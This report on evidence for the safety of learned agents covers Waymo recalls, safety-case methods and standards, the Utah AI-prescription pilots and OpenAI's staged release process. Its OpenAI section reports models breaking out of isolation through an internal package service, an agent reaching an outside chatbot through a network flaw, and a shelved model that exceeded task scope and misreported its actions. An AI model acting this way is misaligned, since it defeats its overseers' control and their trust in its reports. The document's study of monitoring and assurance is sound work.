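Waymo has had similar difficulty with roadworks on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day, in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp and entered construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall in June.

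The filing gives two possible reasons for the behaviour: the system failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The new software was meant to improve how the system recognises construction zones and prioritises hazards, and to slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned roadworks and to let remote staff help more. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

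The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from the recall documents, eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes three cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that in another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280.

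California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere, and on 19 November it filed another recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from these events.

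### Police signals and floodwater

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that the car followed the officer's directions at first, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

A rule to obey police signals doesn't specify how long a signal applies once the officer is out of sight. A human driver who had been told to stop would normally keep waiting. A policy that used only its current view would have no record of the signal, much like the agent without memory that failed when researchers pushed it across a corridor. The public accounts don't establish whether Waymo's system failed for this reason.

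New places can also expose faults. In April 2026, floodwater in San Antonio carried away an unoccupied Waymo car, which the company recovered four days later, according to EVwire. Waymo recovered another car from high water in the city that month. The resulting recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), explains that on faster roads a car may slow for a flooded lane but not stop, even after detecting the water. Waymo first responded by limiting driving during intense rain and in areas prone to flash floods.

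Paoletto reports that Waymo operates in 15 US cities and expands in steps, from closed-course trials to phased testing on public roads. Its crash comparison covers only five areas, which do not include San Antonio, and no significant snowfall. A good record in Phoenix is therefore little evidence of how the cars will handle winter in a colder city.

### How many vehicles the recalls cover

Press reports give different figures for the size of the November recalls. The Machine Record, a register of incidents, mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles, but that is the number in the June filing, so the report may have reused it. Rivers gives 4,488, which covers cars with the fifth- or sixth-generation driving system.

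| Action | Problem | Vehicles | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, December 2025 | School buses | 3,067 | Installed by 17 November 2025 |
| Recall, May 2026 | Flooded lanes | 3,791 | Interim limits on driving |
| Recall, June 2026 | Freeway construction | 3,871 | Installed by 29 June 2026 |
| Query, November 2026 | School buses | 2,895 | Under review |
| Recall, November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | In development |
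| Recall, November 2026 | Police signals | 4,488 | Installed by 6 November 2026 |

These numbers mostly reflect the size of the fleet. In the school bus and June freeway filings, Waymo estimated that all the listed vehicles had the defect, because they ran the same software. The numbers don't show how many cars misbehaved, or how often.

### Why the average can hide these failures

Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour in the school bus recall or from the closed-lane events of the autumn, so those incidents do not affect its crash rates. The behaviour could still be dangerous. If a car had a one in a thousand chance of hitting a child each time it passed a stopped school bus, fifty passes would still end without an injury about 95 per cent of the time. The main comparison is even less informative about closed freeway lanes, because its crash rates for human drivers cover only surface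 streets.

Because the cars share software, their failures are also less independent than those of human drivers. Seven cars entered Bay Area construction lanes on one day. If one car misreads a closure, the next will probably do the same, so a fault can recur until somebody closes the route or changes the software.

The long record makes estimated rates of common crashes much less subject to chance, but it combines many software releases. Waymo's system was covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. At that rate, the release that caused the school bus problem drove roughly 14 million miles during the seven weeks or so it was in wide use before the fix began to arrive. Human drivers would have about three serious crashes over that distance, so even a record of none would be only just enough to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the release was no worse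 than a human driver.

A repair is also a new release, so it needs its own test of generalisation. Waymo validated the school bus fix before installing it, although the recall filing doesn't describe how. A thorough test would vary the situation well beyond the incidents that prompted the repair. In Atlanta the car came from a side street, while in the January incident it was facing the bus across an undivided road. The tester could also add traffic waiting behind the car, or vary whether the bus was about to move, to see if either made the car set off early. Reports from the road can suggest such changes, but they rarely show which cue the system used.

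### Waymo's defence and the case against it

The Machine Record notes that Waymo describes the November recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety. That description has some merit. Waymo's own monitoring identified the first known school bus event, and the company updated the whole fleet within three weeks of deciding on a fix. Owners of ordinary cars often have to take them to a dealer for recall repairs. A company that looked less carefully for faults might file fewer recalls without being any safer, so the number of recalls is a poor measure of safety.

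Waymo can also point out that human drivers pass school buses illegally. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that Austin's school district recorded thousands of illegal passes in one school year and that officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers. If Waymo's injury figures are right, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars over the same distance. Taking every Waymo car off the road because of illegal passes could therefore cause more injuries overall.

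The critics' best evidence is that the same failures recurred. California's regulator based its ban on the cars repeatedly entering active construction zones, even after corrective actions and restrictions. The Austin district had asked only for a pause at certain times of day. Someone can support either measure and still accept that the cars are safer on average. Restricting the cars in situations where they are failing keeps most of the benefit of their other driving, and it is much easier to justify than relying on an untested repair. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the California restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

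Hawkins reports in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that some safety advocates also consider Waymo's data incomplete. The IIHS findings make it unlikely that missing data explain the whole reduction in crashes, but they can't show how well the cars handle a rare situation that seldom ends in a crash.

### What the public record leaves out

The school bus and June freeway filings both leave the field for the cause of the defect blank. The school bus filing mentions a new prediction method, which may well be learned, and a preference for not blocking other vehicles, which engineers could have written by hand. The fault may lie in either one or in their interaction. These cases are good evidence about complete driving systems but much weaker evidence about learned policies.

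It is also unclear how often the cars meet these situations. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Twenty illegal passes would be a failure rate of 1 per cent in 2,000 encounters and 0.01 per cent in 200,000. Without the number of encounters, outsiders can't check Waymo's belief that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, or calculate how much the fix helped.

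Whether a failure becomes public depends partly on whether someone records it. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. A district without such cameras could have just as many violations and report none. Federal crash reports don't include these violations unless the car hits something. They also leave out cars that block a street or delay an ambulance without crashing, so minor disruption rarely appears in the national data.

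Some incidents also have no clear test oracle. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car was cautious enough for its surroundings. Obeying the speed limit would not be enough to show that it was, because a careful driver might go well below the limit when children are nearby.

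The public data are too poor to compare Waymo with other operators. The IIHS found 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles that people would probably have reported to the police, compared with 89 for Waymo, including those with a human supervisor. Only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates per driverless mile.

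## Safety cases and approval before deployment

Before the warehouse robot starts work, the company has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. It may have records of random trials, interventions, failure searches and retrained copies, along with a proof and a runtime monitor. No formula combines these into one number, so engineers set them out as an argument, called a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) ties a safety case to a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case for one warehouse doesn't cover another with steeper ramps until somebody checks which parts of the argument still hold.

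### The York argument for reinforcement learning

Bragg and Habli outlined a safety case for systems that use reinforcement learning. They drew it in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a main claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Their main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Notes beside it have to define "acceptably safe", the system and its environment.

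Four smaller claims support the main one: the system is in a safe configuration; it can change its behaviour in response to rewards and punishments without creating new hazards; if it can't, it can move safely into a fail-safe state; and that state provides at least minimum safety. Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for these claims to later work. Their argument also assumes an agent that keeps learning during operation, whereas the warehouse robot's weights stay fixed between updates. For this robot, the second claim means that an update must not introduce new hazards. Waymo's school bus recall shows how an update can make such a claim false.

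Bragg and Habli name seven challenges in completing the argument. Several are about what to aim for. People disagree about how to trade safety against privacy or liberty, so somebody has to choose whose values count. Somebody also has to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and to set rewards and penalties that are strict enough to keep the agent safe but not so strict that it is useless. Constraints on learning raise a similar problem, because an agent that can never do anything wrong may not learn what "safe" means. Bragg and Habli suggest letting the agent make its mistakes in simulation, but they acknowledge that simulated environments differ from real ones.

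The other challenges arise in operation. Accidents are a lagging indicator of danger, so the company also needs leading indicators, such as a rising number of late stops. It must also choose the fail-safe response carefully, because a car that hands control to its driver at high speed may create more danger than one that waits until it has slowed down. The last challenge is whether the agent could update its own safety case as it learns, an idea that Bragg and Habli call highly contentious. One weakness of this idea is that nothing would prompt a robot that relies on yellow signs to report that it can't recognise oil.

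### A short safety case for the warehouse robot

Suppose the company claims that version 3 of the robot, driving at up to 1.5 metres per second in the northern warehouse, will injure people no more than once in 100 years of operation. The table gives a much shortened version of the argument for this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot responds acceptably to spills | 45 clean episodes drawn at random from past incidents; interventions with and without yellow signs | Most past spills were water |
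| If the robot responds badly, a simple controller stops it in time | Proof about stopping distance | The proof assumes dry-floor braking; the lidar can miss a person lying down |
| The robot is safe once it has stopped | Trials of the fallback in every aisle | It may block a fire exit |
| Updates add no new hazards | The company repeats all tests on each version | Old tests may not cover what the update changed |

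Each row has a different weakness, so each draws on different evidence. The random episodes reduce luck in sampling, and the interventions address one coincidental cue. Luck in training matters most in the last row, because the next version may lack whatever made this one behave well.

These doubts can determine whether the robot meets its target. Suppose it meets a spill with somebody nearby ten times a year. The 45 episodes without a failure give 90 per cent confidence that its failure probability is no more than 5 per cent, so it could respond dangerously up to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 times a year. If the simple controller prevents 99 in 100 of the resulting injuries, the expected rate is up to 0.005 injuries a year, or one in 200 years, which meets the target.

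But this calculation assumes that the robot and the simple controller fail independently, and oil can cause both to fail. If all the dangerous spills are oil, and the controller stops the robot in time on only half of the oily floors, the rate is 0.25 injuries a year, or one every four years. The evidence in the table is the same, but the company has now accounted for a doubt it had already written down. It has to test the brakes on oil or lower the speed limit before it can make the claim.

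### ISO 21448 and the unknown hazardous scenarios

Those doubts are about dangers that somebody has noticed. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022 for road vehicles, gives developers a way to organise the search for the others. It deals with cars that cause harm although nothing in them is broken, for instance because low sun blinds a camera. It sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The warehouse company's scenarios might look like this to an outsider who knew everything:

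| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the company | Water with a yellow sign | Oil on a ramp |
| Unknown to the company | Spilled packing foam | Clear oil beside a reflective rack |

To handle known hazards, the developer finds what sets off the dangerous behaviour (the triggering condition), then changes the design or restricts the robot's use. For example, the developer might improve the robot's tyres or keep it off ramps. The developer then has to show through tests that the remaining risk meets a criterion chosen in advance.

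Developers need to look for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about. They can run long trials in varied places, simulate random combinations of conditions, search for failures and study incidents involving similar systems. Once they find a scenario, they can deal with it as a known one. They continue until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they keep watching for new scenarios after release.

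The difficulty is knowing when to stop, because nobody can count what is unknown. Statistics offers a rough guide in the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose the company has recorded 1,000 near misses and sorted them by cause, and 30 of the causes appear exactly once. The chance that the next near miss has a new cause is then about

30 / 1,000 = 3 per cent

This assumes that conditions stay the same, and it does not indicate how serious the new cause will be. It also depends on how finely the company sorts its causes. If the company counts "oil" and "oil beside a reflective rack" as one cause, the log will seem more complete than it is.

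Retraining a learned agent may turn a known safe scenario into a hazardous one, and the company won't find out if it no longer tests that scenario.

### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, addresses unspecified situations through the safety case and sets no pass mark for performance. Developers must work through long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and either address them or explain why they don't apply. This helps teams find hazards that are new to them but known to others. Developers must also track safety performance indicators, which measure whether particular claims still hold in use. If the warehouse's safety case claims that the robot detects people at five metres, an indicator would count late detections, so an unexpected failure would be evidence against that claim even if nobody was hurt.

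AMLAS, from the University of York, covers only the learned component. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. In each stage, the developer gathers evidence and uses it to fill in a reusable argument pattern. After a bad result, the developer can return to an earlier stage, even to the requirements. AMLAS addresses unspecified situations mainly by requiring data that cover the intended operating conditions and verification on data not used in training.

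However, AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements. If the company's hazard analysis leaves out oil, AMLAS gives the company no reason to collect data on oil. The company could therefore use ISO 21448 to look for missing scenarios, AMLAS to build the argument about the policy, and the lists in UL 4600 to check the whole safety case for gaps. The company would still depend on people thinking of the right hazards, but those people would no longer be only its own staff.

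*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, using the example of a vehicle that delivers goods. Reinforcement learning complicates the safety argument because the reward influences which situations the agent explores, and so which data it learns from. The data and learning stages therefore overlap, and a developer who changes the reward may have to revise the argument about the data too. The researchers had only planned to try the method on a physical robot, so their example shows how to construct such an argument but not how well it predicts safety in operation.

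### Aviation, vehicle and EU rules

These standards and methods don't bind anyone unless a law, regulator or contract adopts them. In European aviation, the rules for machine learning are unfinished, and so is EUROCAE's industry standard. EASA, the European regulator, published its first detailed proposal for comment in November 2025 and planned a second to apply the first to particular parts of aviation. Under EASA's approach, developers define the conditions in which the learned component will work, show that their data represent those conditions, and test the component on separate data. They also check that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. In service, the system must detect when it is outside its intended conditions, and operators must record data for further safety analysis.

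For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane keeping on motorways since 2021. Manufacturers have to pass track and road tests and an audit of their safety analysis. In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a much broader draft regulation on automated driving and sent it to its parent body, WP.29, for a vote scheduled for June. The draft requires a safety case, an audited safety management system, and tests on tracks and public roads. Manufacturers would also have to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems, so the draft relies more on evidence gathered after approval than a fixed set of driving tests could.

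The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they define beforehand. They also have to keep automatic logs, make human oversight possible, and collect data on the system's performance in use. They must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or 10 if somebody has died. The Act doesn't set a maximum failure probability. The risk analysis it requires covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks, so unforeseen behaviour is handled mostly through monitoring and incident reports.

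Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself and August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Cars and aircraft are largely exempt from these direct duties because the Act leaves them to vehicle and aviation rules.

### Staged release in Utah

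A regulator can also approve an agent in steps, using evidence from a small release to decide whether to allow a larger one. Utah is doing this with Nolla Health's AI system, which prescribes acne creams, in a pilot that ends on 5 October 2027. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. In the third, a doctor reviews a sample each week.

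The second stage ends at the 500th patient according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, but covers 500 patients according to ASCO AI in Oncology. The table uses the 500th patient. It shows what a record without errors would establish, using the formula for a clean record, and how likely such a record would be if the system had a rare fault.

| Clean cases | Upper bound on error rate, 95% confidence | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 error | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 error |
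|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% | 95% |

If the second stage covers 500 further patients, the bound after 600 clean cases is 0.5 per cent. Samples of this size are large enough to detect a system that often chooses the wrong cream, but they provide very little evidence about a dangerous error that affects one patient in 10,000.

The reviewers will probably disagree with some of the system's recommendations. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations in real cases. If the agreement rate were exactly 96 per cent, the chance of 100 agreements in a row would be less than 2 per cent. Four disagreements in 100 would be typical, and would put the upper bound on the disagreement rate at 8.9 per cent. Not every disagreement indicates harm, since two doctors may reasonably prefer different creams. The reviewers therefore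 have to record which disagreements concern safety, or the state will learn little about the risk from the figure.

Stages also limit how many people an undetected fault can affect. If the true error rate were 3 per cent, the second stage would produce about 15 wrong prescriptions among 500 patients, and the daily reviews could catch many of them early. That may be tolerable for acne creams, but it would not be for a drug that could kill a patient before the next review.

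The Nolla system can choose only from approved treatments, so it can't invent a prescription. This prevents a lot of unspecified behaviour, but it doesn't restrict what patients submit. A patient may upload a photograph of a rash that isn't acne, and the system might still choose an acne cream. Weekly samples are a weak check on rare cases like this. If a doctor reviewed 50 of every 1,000 prescriptions, a single bad one would have a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample.

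Another Utah pilot, which tests a system from the company Legion that renews psychiatric prescriptions, sets a numerical threshold for each stage. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the system must agree with doctors on more than 98 per cent of its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. A system with a true agreement rate of 96 per cent would pass the first stage less than 3 per cent of the time. A system that just passes both stages could still have a disagreement rate as high as about 1.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The system must also hand over to a person if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, but this protects patients only when it recognises those signs.

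Sara Gerke, a law professor whom ASCO AI in Oncology interviewed, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review in addition to the state's approval.

### How OpenAI decides

Companies that develop the most capable language models make most release decisions themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring it. A Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), explains how the main protections change as more people use the model.

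| Stage | Use | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation, monitoring |
| Internal | Staff use the model for real work | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
| External | Wide release | Alignment, classifiers, later investigation |

An OpenAI model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each step towards wider use. Before staff can use the model outside isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some of these tests replay records of staff working with Codex, the company's coding agent, which should make them harder for the model to recognise as tests than invented scenarios. Before a wide release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the alarms from internal use. External testers also evaluate the most capable models.

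OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents even earlier, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

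Incidents at OpenAI show why training needs a safety case. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, including OpenAI's research systems. One route out was an internal service for fetching software packages. A safety case that relied on isolation would have contained a false assumption, which more tests of the models in ordinary conversations would not have exposed.

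In a second incident, on 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but most of the delay in this incident came before anyone gave the order. Work now also stops automatically when the monitor detects internet access, which may be the more useful change.

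OpenAI's process can stop a release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Kanchwala reports that safety head Saachi Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting its own actions accurately.

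These results support testing every version afresh, since the predecessor's better record did not carry over. They also matter to a safety case, because an agent that exceeds its authority creates a hazard, and one that misreports its actions weakens the evidence about that hazard. But doing no worse than the previous model is a poor standard by itself, because the previous model may not have been safe enough. Small declines within the noise of the test could also go undetected at each release and add up over several.

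### The risk of one-sided argument

Critics of safety cases, such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that they encourage confirmation bias, because a team that sets out to show that its system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The standard example is a British Nimrod aircraft that was lost to a fire in 2006, killing 14 people. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. The risk of bias is greater with learned agents, because a developer can usually find thousands of successful episodes to cite.

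One-sided counting can be hard to notice. In another Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of its recommendations to renew. When a doctor didn't approve a renewal, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. If second doctors reviewed only the refusals, their opinions could only raise the figure. A fair check would also send some approvals to a second doctor. The 97 per cent may still be closer to the truth, since doctors can be too cautious, but this method can't establish that.

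One remedy is to include the counter-evidence in the safety case. Some safety engineers list defeaters, or reasons a claim might be false, and require the developer to answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The doubts about the warehouse robot are defeaters of this kind. Listing them makes omissions easier to spot, but a team can still choose weak defeaters that it knows how to answer. The company can make this less likely by deciding before the tests which results would block approval, as Utah did with Legion's agreement rates.

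Independent review addresses the bias more directly if the reviewers have enough access and some power. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will assess its models and safeguards under rules covering disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI also keeps the power to decide. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

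Public regulators can have the same problem. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot in April, three months after the state had signed the agreement. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) invited the board to review the results and future proposals, but noted that the board's role is advisory. The state's AI office kept the authority to change or cancel the pilot, so the board's doctors can add expertise and object publicly but can't stop it.

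Without a safety case, the same people would still decide whether to deploy, and outsiders would have less to check. The criticism therefore supports changing who writes and reviews safety cases more than it supports abandoning them. The warehouse company could pay a second team to write the case against deploying the robot, with full access to the logs and the right to run its own tests. If that team finds that nobody has tested the brakes on oil, the robot should stay switched off until they have been tested.
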